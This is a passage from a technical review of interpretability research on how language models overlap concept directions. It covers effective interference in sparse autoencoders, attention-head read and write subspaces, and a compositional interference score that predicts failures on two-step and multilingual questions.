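
A table of cosines doesn't show how often concepts occur together. In the two-word example, the cosine is 1 whether the words always or never appear together. Every reading is exact if they always do, but if they never do, both readings are wrong by half whenever either word appears.

To take this into account, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between concepts i and j as

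Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ.

Here ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between their directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs in which both are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their amounts when both are active. Suppose Mᵢⱼ is 4 for two pairs. The first pair has a cosine of 0.6 but is active together in only 0.1% of inputs, so its effective interference is 0.0024. The second has a cosine of 0.05 and is active together in 40% of inputs, so its effective interference is 0.08, over 30 times as much. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses "incidental interference" for large overlaps between concepts that are rarely or never active together, and "structural interference" for interference that reflects a relationship between the concepts.

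Costa and Tolooshams measured effective interference in sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space and used about 40 of them at a time. In the most constrained version, every direction had length 1, there was no bias, and the same direction was used both to detect a concept and to add it back. During training, the total squared overlap between directions rose, but the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. Training mainly separated directions that were often active together and let the others overlap.

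The lengths of the directions explain why this differs from the results on Wikipedia, where words that appear together had overlapping directions. Suppose two concepts are each present in the amount 1 and their directions have a cosine of ρ. If both directions have a squared length of n, the reading for each concept is n + nρ, which equals the correct value of 1 when n = 1/(1 + ρ). The squared length must therefore be 1 for perpendicular directions and 0.5 for identical ones, as in the example with "Lennon" and "McCartney". If every direction must have length 1, any positive overlap makes the readings too high, and training pushes the directions apart. Costa and Tolooshams prove that a small training step on two positively overlapping concepts reduces their overlap whenever their squared lengths add up to more than 2/(1 + ρ). Shorter directions can overlap without being pushed apart, which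 fits the effect of weight decay on the word autoencoders.

Relaxing the constraints allowed more positive overlap. When the autoencoder had separate weights for detecting concepts, the positive and negative effects of overlap together accounted for about 40 to 50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed vectors, but they partly cancelled, leaving 15 to 25%. Pairs of concepts that were often and strongly active together tended to have positively overlapping write directions, but the read-out for one concept hardly responded to the other. The autoencoders had apparently learned something close to the corrected read-outs described earlier. Publicly released autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B also showed substantial effective interference.

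In these measurements, "constructive" means only that two overlapping parts make the reconstructed vector longer, not that the reconstruction is more accurate, so the figures can't confirm that overlap helps. They also describe the directions an autoencoder happened to learn. Depending on the type of autoencoder, only 3 to 25% of directions had a close match (cosine above 0.9) when training was repeated from a different random start. The overall patterns were stable, but the value for a particular pair of concepts may not be.

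### Familiar and unusual combinations

A reading that depends on context should be less reliable in an unusual context. Suppose that, before any bias, "Christmas" gets 0.2 of its reading from itself and 0.8 from words such as "December" and "carols". In a text about phosphate mining on Christmas Island, the reading would be only 0.2. In a text about carols in December without the word "Christmas", it would be 0.8. A negative bias can remove this false reading, but it also lowers the correct ones. Prieto and colleagues describe this trade-off in their network, where suppressing false readings for "Christmas" makes the word harder to recover when it appears in an unusual context.

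If the same holds for concepts in general, overlap helps with combinations that were common in training but causes errors on rare ones. When a concept appears without the other concepts it usually appears with, the model would underestimate it and partly detect the missing ones. This is an inference, because Prieto and colleagues didn't hold out any combinations of words during training. Their network also only has to reproduce a list of words, whereas later layers of a language model may correct such errors.

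The inference also matters for predicting mistakes from overlap, as Lu and colleagues do for large language models. The same cosine between "Christmas" and "December" could make a text easier or harder to read, depending on whether the two words appear together.

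## Attention heads and layers that use separate subspaces

The word autoencoder must read and write each word along the same direction. A transformer is less restricted, because its attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions, have separate weights for reading and writing. A head can therefore copy one concept from the residual stream without copying another. Studies of this observe a model's weights or vectors, intervene on them, or prove results about simplified models. Only the interventions can show that a trained model uses the separation.

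### How a head reads and writes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head reads is independent of what it copies. To choose where to read, the head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from every position so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. To copy, it uses a value matrix V to turn the residual vector at each position into a much shorter one, often with 64 or 128 entries. It averages these short vectors using the weights, then uses an output matrix O to turn the average into a full-width vector, which it adds to the residual stream at the current position.

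Each entry of the short vector is the inner product of the residual vector with one row of V. If a concept's write direction is perpendicular to every row, the head can't detect the concept. Everything the head writes lies in the span of O's columns.

For example, suppose the residual stream has three coordinates. A word's meaning lies along (1, 0, 0), its spelling lies along (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate is empty. A head with V = (1, 0, 0) and O = (0, 0, 1) copies an earlier word's meaning, but not its spelling, into the third coordinate at the current position. Selective reading doesn't require perpendicular directions. If the spelling direction were (0.6, 0.8, 0), a head could still copy only the meaning by using V = (1, −0.75, 0).

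Heads can avoid interacting by writing to entirely separate subspaces, but there isn't room for all of them to do this. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads of width 128, and its 4,096 dimensions hold only 32 perpendicular subspaces of that size. Some overlap is also necessary, because a later head can use an earlier head's output only if it reads from directions the earlier head writes to.

### Overlap between trained heads

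Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters to measure overlap between heads in one layer that all help copy information from the previous token. The subspaces these heads read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and the subspaces they write to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak. The heads apparently move different information, rather than being near copies of each other, even though they have the same job.

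In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between heads' subspaces show which heads work together. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026), also an observational study, compares heads by the angles between their weight subspaces. On a well-studied task in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something, this method recovered the known connections between heads more clearly than earlier measures did.

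*Beyond Components* (2025) splits each attention head's combined OV matrix into singular directions and finds some that carry gender. Replacing the amounts along these directions with the averages for the opposite gender, and amplifying them, changed which pronoun the model predicted, so the model does use these directions. However, the method guarantees that they are perpendicular, so their right angles aren't a finding about the model.

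A model can represent concepts in separate subspaces of the residual stream without using a separate head for each. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on several independent processes, like the five-process models. These transformers represent each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. Some heads specialized in one process, others contributed to several, and sometimes several heads handled one process together. This is possible because the heads' outputs are added together, so only the sum has to be correct. If two subspaces each need an update of 1, two heads can each supply one full update, or each can supply half of both.

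### Meaning and spelling in Llama-2

The best evidence that different heads carry different kinds of information comes from experiments on copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", and then repeated the list. They recorded each head's output just before the word would reappear and inserted it into a second run whose first half contained different tokens. If this raised the probability of the word's second token, the head was presumably carrying the whole word. They call these heads concept heads. Token heads instead raise the probability of the next token, even in random text.

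They then replaced the outputs of the top heads of one kind with their averages. Without its top concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text exactly. Without its top token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results. These interventions show that the models rely on partly separate routes for meaning and spelling, but they don't measure the angle between the two kinds of information.

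In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of the same heads to separate meaning from spelling in the residual stream of Llama-2-7B. They summed the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads into one matrix, the concept lens. Multiplying a word's vector by this lens keeps mainly what concept heads would copy. They built a token lens from 80 token heads in the same way.

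The lenses were tested on analogies. The vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should be closer to "Beijing" than to any other word in the task. Accuracy was 47% with the raw vectors and 80% with the concept lens. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when given five examples. The token lens worked best for changes in word form, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" to get "dancing".

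Spelling can make the raw analogy "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" miss "Beijing". Suppose each vector is a meaning part plus a perpendicular spelling part, the four words' spelling parts are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and the meaning parts give exactly the meaning of "Beijing". The result also contains the spelling of "Athens" minus that of "Greece" plus that of "China", so its squared distance from "Beijing" is 4. Its squared distance from "China" is 2 plus the squared length of the step from country to capital. If that step has a squared length below 2, the result is closer to "China" than to "Beijing". Removing the spelling parts reduces the distance from "Beijing" to zero.

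Neither lens is a strict projection onto a small subspace, because the sum of 80 heads' matrices spans all 4,096 dimensions, but keeping only the 256 strongest dimensions didn't lower accuracy. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, a lens built from every head in the model did at least as well as the specialized ones.

This study is observational, although the heads were identified through interventions. It doesn't report the angle between the meaning and spelling subspaces, and a lens could separate them even if they overlapped, as the row (1, −0.75, 0) does. Comparing words after multiplying them by a lens L is the same as using the inner product defined by the matrix LᵀL. A lens therefore gives another choice of inner product, based on what a group of heads reads, whereas Park and colleagues derived theirs from the vocabulary.

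### Adding a task to a word

Models seem to do similar arithmetic themselves when a prompt contains examples. After "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", the next word should be "Beijing". Earlier experiments suggested that the model first forms a task vector for "capital of" and then adds it to the vector for "China", much as a researcher adds a steering vector. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) gives some related observational evidence. In six language models doing such tasks, questions and answers formed separate clusters along a few selected axes.

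Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, give a theory of how training could produce this. Each task, such as "capital of", has a task vector a and a perpendicular vector b, both of length 1. The sign of b distinguishes two items within the task. One country is 0.1a + b and its capital is a + b, while the other country is 0.1a − b and its capital is a − b. Adding a to the first country gives 1.1a + b, which has a cosine of 0.999 with the right capital and 0.05 with the wrong one.

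Adding the task vector can fail to identify the right capital if the vector also contains features of the examples. If the model extracts a + b instead of a, adding this to the second country gives (a + b) + (0.1a − b) = 1.1a, which is equally close to both capitals.

Bu and colleagues prove that the training data determine which of these happens in a simplified transformer with one attention layer. In a sentence such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the words before "Japan" indicate the task but no particular country. A model trained on such sentences by gradient descent learns to extract an almost pure task vector, and its error on new prompts can become arbitrarily small. If the training data are lists of countries and capitals, the extracted vector keeps a substantial component along b, and the error stays above a fixed level. In a simulation, this error was about 0.2. The model trained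 on sentences can also handle new words if their directions are perpendicular to each other and to the task directions.

The theory assumes low noise, one-token answers and exactly perpendicular directions. Because it assumes perpendicular directions, it can't explain why directions in real models are nearly perpendicular. Bu and colleagues motivate that assumption by plotting vectors from GPT-2 medium, where the question words have only a small component along the task vector.

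If a and b in the example had a cosine of 0.3, adding a to the second country would give a vector whose inner product with the unit-length vector for the right capital is 1.24, compared with 0.08 for the wrong capital. Near-orthogonality is therefore enough for this arithmetic, and even a moderate overlap is tolerable when only one task is involved.

### Keeping computation away from the output

A head's output could also interfere with the model's prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, studied this in 12-layer transformers with a width of 768 and about 125 million parameters. Oskin applied the model's output step to each layer's write alone and measured the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits. In the five usable models from nine training runs, the attention writes were 75 to 96 degrees from the final logits at every depth. The feed-forward part,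 which processes each position separately, had writes about 85 degrees from the final logits for most of the model and about 55 degrees at the end.

Oskin interprets this observation as computation in directions that the output step discards, but a 90-degree angle doesn't show that. For example, if the final logits are (1, 0, 0), a write that produces logits of (0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to them but still favours the second token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives some independent support for a narrow output channel. On restricted sets of prompts, the part of the residual stream that the output step uses had fewer than 20 effective dimensions.

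Oskin also rotated the value vectors of the trained models' heads 10 degrees towards the read-out. This raised the prediction loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. At 20 degrees, it raised the loss 84 times as much as a random rotation. When each position kept its own rotated value instead of averaging over positions, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14. Oskin attributes the extra loss to averaging, which blurs together the predictions of different positions when the vectors already favour particular next tokens.

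The control without averaging makes this convincing evidence that the trained models rely on the separation. The ratios are large partly because small random rotations do little damage, and at 40 degrees the ratio is only 16. Blurring also can't directly explain why the feed-forward writes are just as far from the final logits, since feed-forward layers do no averaging. Oskin suggests that the feed-forward writes share the workspace that attention needs, which is plausible but untested.

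### What unchanged benchmarks imply

A trained model may rely on the separation even if another model could do without it. To test this, Oskin trained new models with a penalty that pushed the logits computed at every layer towards the direction of the final logits. Other models had a fixed rotation halfway through, with a penalty that kept the first half perpendicular to the final logits and the second half aligned with them. The rotation was either dense, which mixed all coordinates, or sparse, which only swapped neighbouring coordinates and changed some signs.

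| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Aligned with the read-out | 6 of 15 | 0.258 | 19.5 | 14 |
| Dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 | 54 |
| Sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 | 30 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text in general, so lower is better. Scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, were also nearly the same. The last column is an average over the first part of the model, where alignment cut the workspace from about 25 effective dimensions to 14.

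This null result counts against the claim that a transformer needs the separation to predict text well, at least at this size. It is consistent with the rotation experiment, because rotating the values in a finished model breaks an arrangement that later layers depend on, whereas training with the penalty lets all the layers adapt. The benchmarks also don't support the idea that a larger workspace is better, since scores hardly changed as its size ranged from 14 to 54 dimensions.

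The aligned models compensated with unusually large contributions that nearly cancelled. On average, their feed-forward parts added 9,103 to the logit of the answer and their attention parts subtracted 8,113, while the feed-forward total in ordinary models was only 255. This might make a model fragile, but these benchmarks don't test for that. The penalty may also make training less reliable, although 6 usable runs out of 15 and 5 out of 9 are too few to tell.

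Part of the drop to 14 dimensions could come from extra variance along the read-out, where the penalty makes writes much larger, so the model didn't necessarily lose 11 directions. Oskin's measure is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal axes. With 25 equal variances of 1, it gives 25. Raising one of them to 6.5 lowers it to 14, although the other 24 are unchanged.

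A different penalty, which pushed each layer's predicted probabilities to match the final ones, did lower the scores. At the highest strength, LAMBADA accuracy fell to 0.142. However, this penalty makes the early layers predict the answer before the model has done most of its computation, so the drop may have little to do with angles. Oskin acknowledges that the missing dimensions could matter in larger models or on other tasks. Questions that require a model to keep many facts separate would be a better test. The benefit of the larger workspace remains a conjecture until someone finds a task on which the aligned models do worse.

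### Concept directions turn between layers

These angles also depend on where in the model they are measured. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts, such as negation, sarcasm and urgency, through 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. A concept's direction at each layer was the difference of means from about 250 pairs of texts. Henry divided the layers into segments, each centred on a layer where the two groups of texts were especially far apart, and compared the concept's direction at the start and end of each segment. The mean cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. For 15.4% of the combinations of model and concept, it was below 0.1.

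Estimation noise explains only a little of this, because two estimates from separate halves of the data had a cosine of about 0.97 at the same layer. But Henry made this comparison only at layers where the concept was easiest to detect, and the estimates at the start of a segment are probably noisier. The value of 0.285 also depends on how the method divides the layers into segments, because directions turn further in longer segments.

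Besides observing the turning, Henry removed the direction found at the end of each segment. This reduced the separation between the two groups of texts at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Later layers therefore depend on that direction to keep the groups apart. Henry did not measure the effect on the text the model produces.

A concept's direction can change between layers while the old direction remains useful for detecting the concept. Elhage and colleagues note that information added to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. Suppose a concept's difference of means is (1, 0) at one layer and later layers add (0, 3). The new difference is (1, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the old one, but a head that reads along (1, 0) still receives the original difference of 1. Testing each early direction on later layers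 would show how often this happens.

Henry's result also doesn't show that the angle between two concepts changes, because rotating all the concepts together preserves the angles between them. In Oskin's models, concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A single rotation, fitted without using the concepts, explained 93% of the variation in their new positions, compared with 76% for assuming that they hadn't moved. Angles between concepts should therefore be similar in neighbouring layers of these small models. But changes that the rotation doesn't explain could add up over many layers, so an angle measured at one layer is weak evidence about the angle at a distant layer.

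Models trained from different random starts also appear to differ mainly by a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine versions of Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder trained on one version failed on the others, but after a single rotation of their vectors, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance. A concept's direction in one model therefore can't be reused directly in another, but the angles between concept directions may well carry over.

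## Predicting failures on two-step and multilingual questions

A model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet give the wrong answer when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed that the geometry of a model's vectors can predict such failures. Their hypothesis is that a model reliably combines two concepts if their vectors are nearly orthogonal, and tends to fail if the vectors are close together. (The machine-learning conference ICML lists the work under the title *Lossy Superposition*.)

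The prediction uses only vectors from the single questions, so it could save a lot of work. Testing every combination of 1,000 facts and ten languages would mean translating every question and running 10,000 tests.

### The interference score

Lu and colleagues measure overlap with a compositional interference score, or CI. For each concept in a combination, one adds up the absolute cosines between its vector and the vectors of the other concepts. CI is the largest of these sums divided by the number of concepts n:

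CI = (1/n) · maxᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For two concepts, CI is half the absolute cosine, so it is 0.05 for a cosine of 0.1 and 0.30 for a cosine of 0.6. If three concepts have pairwise cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the sums are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and CI is 0.7/3, or 0.23.

The sum comes from sparse recovery theory, but how much an overlap hurts depends on how later layers read the vector. If those layers correct for the overlap, it causes no interference and only amplifies noise, by less than 1% at a cosine of 0.1 and by 25% at 0.6.

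Lu and colleagues assume that the model's read-outs deviate slightly from the ideal. In their proof, the extra error this causes is at most the size of the deviation times the length of the combined vector. For two fully present concepts with directions of length 1, that length is 1.48 at a cosine of 0.1 and 1.79 at 0.6, so this upper bound rises by only 21%. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect more errors at higher cosines, but not an estimate of how many.

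It also gives little reason to ignore the sign of the cosine when both concepts are present in positive amounts. At a cosine of −0.6, the combined vector has a length of 0.89, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular directions, so the limit is lower. Yet CI is 0.30, the same as for a cosine of 0.6.

### From single questions to a ranking

For two-step questions, the method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the single questions, such as "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell", and record the residual stream at the last token.
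2. Sort these vectors into clusters and subtract each cluster's mean from its members.
3. Compute CI at every layer and keep the layer where it best predicts failures on a small development set. For the artificial commands described below, this set was 10% of the held-out commands.
4. Rank the remaining combinations from the highest CI to the lowest.

The third step does require the model's answers to some combined questions, but the ranking then covers combinations that nobody has tried.

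Subtracting each cluster's mean matters because the vectors also contain traces of the prompt's format, language and type of task. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but if both belong to a cluster with the mean (10, 0, 0), subtracting that mean leaves perpendicular vectors. Subtraction can also make vectors from different clusters more similar. The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of 0.01, but subtracting their cluster means, (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), leaves identical vectors.

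Without this step, the method failed on two-step questions in Llama-3.2-3B, as the model answered correctly more often when CI was higher (correlation 0.178). Lu and colleagues trace this to differences between groups of questions. For example, arithmetic questions might have high cosines and be easy, while factual questions have low cosines and are hard. Even if more overlap went with more errors within each group, pooling the groups would reverse the relationship.

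The result therefore depends on the choice of clusters. For Llama-3.2-3B, Lu and colleagues identified them by looking at plots of the vectors, which leaves room for judgement. For the other large models, they used a standard clustering algorithm, and CI still predicted failures. The result probably doesn't come from choosing convenient clusters.

Lu and colleagues test for near-orthogonality after centering, which subtracts a cluster's mean from each of its members. Centering resembles removing a shared concept, as in partial orthogonality, but it subtracts the same vector from every member, whereas projection removes however much of the shared direction each vector contains.

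### Small models and SCAN commands

The first experiments used SCAN, an artificial language of commands that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018. A model must translate "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP, or "walk after run" into RUN WALK, as *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) explains. SCAN can test whether a model that knows "jump" and has seen "walk twice" can also follow "jump twice". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the recurrent networks in the original study were almost perfect on randomly selected new commands, but did very badly on words they had learned only in isolation.

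Lu and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers with widths of 8, 12, 32 and 64. The training data covered between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands but always contained 100,000 examples. They represented each word as the average of the model's states over training commands that contained it. Then they computed CI for the set of words in each new command.

They used the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) to measure how well CI finds failures. If you check commands from highest CI to lowest, precision is the share of commands checked so far that are failures, and recall is the share of all failures found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 if every failure comes before every success. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the failure rate, which is the baseline.

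| Width | Commands covered in training | Baseline (failure rate) | PR-AUC | Correlation of CI with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | .297 | .459 | −.283 |
| 64 | 4% | .209 | .319 | −.219 |
| 8 | 8% | .532 | .572 | −.121 |
| 8 | 16% | .234 | .257 | −.075 |
| 64 | 16% | .015 | .076 | −.139 |
| 8 | 32% | .051 | .089 | −.140 |

CI beat the baseline in all 11 settings where accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect, and shuffled scores almost never did as well. The improvement ranged from tiny to substantial. In some models with nearly perfect accuracy, the correlation was slightly positive, but these models failed too rarely to estimate it reliably.

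Lack of space can't be the whole explanation. SCAN has only 13 input words, so a model of width 64 could give every word its own perpendicular direction, while a model of width 8 could not. Yet at 8% and 16% coverage, CI predicted individual failures better at width 64 than at width 8. Lu and colleagues also found that low coverage made the vectors cluster by role, with actions in one group and words such as "twice" in another. Too little training on certain combinations might therefore cause both the overlap and the errors.

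### Two-step questions

Most of the two-step questions came from a collection that Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) built for *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* They include factual questions, such as what the capital is of the country where a landmark stands, and tasks such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish. Lu and colleagues added several unusual combinations, such as doubling an artist's birth year, for a total of 26 datasets. They kept only the examples where the model answered both single questions correctly, so a wrong answer to the combined question means the model failed to combine the steps.

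| Model | Baseline (failure rate) | PR-AUC | Correlation, single questions | Correlation, groups of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | .784 | .873 | −.210 | −.855 |
| OLMo-7B | .786 | .836 | −.146 | −.902 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .603 | .699 | −.207 | −.914 |

For the last column, Lu and colleagues sorted the combined questions by CI, divided them into bins, and correlated CI with accuracy across the bins. (An appendix gives the strength for Llama as 0.885 instead of 0.855.) Correlations across bins can be much stronger than correlations across individual questions, because averaging hides most of the variation between questions. For example, if accuracy fell steadily from 31% in the first of ten equal bins to 13% in the last, the correlation would be −1 across bins but only about −0.14 across individual questions.

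The item-level results better show how well CI predicts a particular failure. In Llama, the correlation of −0.210 means CI accounts for about 4% of the variance in whether an answer is correct. The PR-AUC of .873 is only .089 above the .784 that a random ranking would score. That gain is 41% of the possible improvement over a random ranking, compared with about 24% for Qwen and 23% for OLMo. CI is therefore good enough to pick out a harder set of test questions, but not to decide whether a particular answer will be wrong.

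Lu and colleagues also tried to predict the average difficulty of whole categories by comparing subspaces instead of single vectors. The correlation was −0.61 in Llama. It was −0.36 in OLMo and −0.25 in Qwen, and neither was statistically significant, so there is less evidence that CI works at this level.

### Facts in other languages

The third setting treats a question in another language as a combination of a fact and a language. The idea is that a model converts the question into a form shared between languages, retrieves the answer, and then expresses it in the original language. Lu and colleagues tested the model in ten languages on facts it knew in English.

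They took the fact's vector from the English question and represented the language with a subspace, which they estimated for Llama-3.2-3B from 1,200 passages of web text in that language. CI then measured the overlap between the fact's vector and the axes of this subspace. The table gives each PR-AUC followed by its baseline in brackets.

| Language | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
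| Dutch | .419 (.219) | .380 (.316) | .242 (.217) |
| Spanish | .509 (.326) | .607 (.472) | .349 (.243) |
| Russian | .495 (.331) | .870 (.717) | .575 (.400) |
| Korean | .769 (.710) | .635 (.528) | .550 (.422) |
| Japanese | .697 (.610) | .412 (.398) | .372 (.309) |
| Chinese | .650 (.587) | .663 (.588) | .226 (.237) |

CI beat the baseline in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and language, and the difference was significant in 28. Because facts were compared within each language, a model's overall weakness in a language such as Korean can't explain the result. The correlations for individual questions in Llama-3.2-3B were again modest, ranging from −0.081 for Chinese to −0.288 for Dutch.

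The one clear exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, where CI did slightly worse than chance. The model's low failure rate in Chinese doesn't explain this, because it failed even less often in Dutch and French, where CI beat the baseline. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese data, may retrieve some facts in Chinese without going through the English representation. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and didn't test it.

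Applying CI to a subspace is also a problem because the score adds the absolute cosines with each axis, so it depends on which axes are chosen. For the same fact and plane, if the projection of the fact's vector onto the plane has length 0.6, the sum is 0.6 when the projection lies along one axis but 0.85 when it lies halfway between two. Lu and colleagues fix the axes with a standard matrix decomposition, which makes the scores reproducible, but the length of the projection would be a more natural measure of overlap.

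The results were again weaker for categories of facts, such as national capitals. On held-out facts in Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between CI and accuracy was significant in five of the ten languages. It ranged from −0.68 for Ukrainian to 0.11 for Vietnamese.

### Answers without an intermediate step

Interference between two steps can explain an error only if the model takes two steps, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models often don't. They studied Llama 3 (3B) with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its earlier states to show which words each state makes most likely. When the model found an antonym and translated it into Spanish, the English antonym usually appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared before the year.

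Khandelwal and Pavlick call the second kind of processing direct, since the model seems to go straight from the film to the year. Most examples were clearly of one kind or the other. Of the correctly answered examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how prominently the intermediate answer appeared. A low score doesn't prove that the model skipped the step, because the logit lens can miss information in a different form.

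An intervention supports the distinction, though. Khandelwal and Pavlick took an internal state from a run in which the model translated one word's antonym into German, and inserted it into a run in which the model translated a second word's antonym into Spanish. Support for the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on average, and support for the Spanish antonym of the first word rose by 0.20. The inserted state therefore contained an intermediate answer that the model could use for a different second step. The effects were smaller for questions about companies and their products, but larger when the intermediate answer was visible than when it wasn't.

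Geometry also helps predict which route the model takes. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector that leads from the input embedding of each question's subject to the output vector of its answer, like the step from "king" to "queen". The better this vector fitted, the less often the intermediate answer appeared, and the fit accounted for 65% of the variance between tasks. Accuracy was only weakly related to the route (22% of the variance), so models can answer correctly either way.

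These results complicate the explanation of CI. The vectors for "director of *Cape Fear*" and "birth year of Martin Scorsese" come from two separate questions. If a model goes directly from *Cape Fear* to 1942, the states those vectors represent may not occur while it answers the combined question. The overlap between the vectors might still predict errors, but interference between the steps wouldn't be the reason.

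Lu and colleagues attribute CI's failure for Chinese in Qwen to direct retrieval. By the same reasoning, CI should predict failures best for antonyms and translations, where the intermediate answer is visible, and worst for films and birth years. Khandelwal and Pavlick's measure could test this. If CI predicted failures equally well for both groups, interference between two successive steps would be a less likely explanation.

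### Other reasons why two steps fail

Combining two steps without writing down the intermediate answer is hard even for models that know both facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the rate of such failures the compositionality gap. On four representative tasks, the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, but didn't improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. It was 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones.

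*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to answer two-step questions appears late in training. Every model tested could answer a simple question about a person's birth year, but most were close to guessing when they first had to work out who an unnamed person was. Only models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. A score computed from single questions can't reflect the effect of such text.

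Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained eight-layer transformers on artificial facts and on some two-step questions built from them. The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in training, but kept failing if that fact had appeared only on its own, even though they had learned it.

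These failures seem to come from where the model retrieves each fact. For a single question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. For a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they never learned to do. Training only the upper layers on the missing facts greatly improved the results. A looped design also greatly improved them by running the same layers twice, so that the second pass can use what the first pass learned. Accuracy on new questions whose second fact had never served as a second step then rose to between 84% and 97%, depending on whether the first fact had.

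In the looped models, success coincided with high overlap. The cosine between the state for the intermediate answer and the state for the same entity as an ordinary input was 0.81, compared with about zero in the standard models. This makes sense because a layer can reuse stored facts about Orwell only if the state for "the author of *1984*" resembles the state for "George Orwell". *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) similarly concludes that, in standard artificial tasks, a model can learn the two steps with entirely separate features and then be unable to combine them.

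CI doesn't distinguish this kind of overlap from the harmful kind. The two vectors in the example come from a question whose answer is Orwell and a question about Orwell, so some of their overlap may represent the link the model needs. In the autoencoder, overlap between the directions of related words also improved the readings. Lu and colleagues mention this possibility because accuracy in OLMo and Qwen didn't rise steadily within the first 10% of the ranking, where CI is highest. Separating positive from negative cosines and removing the part of each vector that represents the shared entity would make the test more informative.

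### How well the controls work

Lu and colleagues tested several other explanations, mostly on SCAN. Every ranking compares commands within one model, so differences between strong and weak models can't produce the correlation. Long commands are harder and contain more concepts, but CI generally still predicted failures among commands of the same length. The relationship was weaker for commands with only two concepts, where many errors came from mixing up words such as "twice" and "thrice". That is a little worrying, because these commands are SCAN's closest counterpart to the two-step questions.

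They also compared CI with how often the words in a command appeared in training, separately and together. CI correlated most strongly with correctness in 11 of 13 settings. In the model of width 12 with 4% coverage, for instance, the correlations were −0.112 for frequency, −0.137 for co-occurrence and −0.283 for CI. This rules out two simple explanations, but not others that depend on the training data, such as how many different commands each word appeared in.

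One control used 75 models trained on the same data from different random starts. If the data alone determined which commands were hard, a ranking from any of these models should predict a given model's failures equally well. For each model, Lu and colleagues ordered all 75 rankings from worst to best by how well they predicted its failures. A model's own ranking came 42nd on average, when chance would put it 38th. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), so a model's own geometry contains some extra information. But the difference is small, which suggests that most of what CI predicts is common to all models trained on the same data. The test was also hard because these models failed on only about 1.5% of commands.

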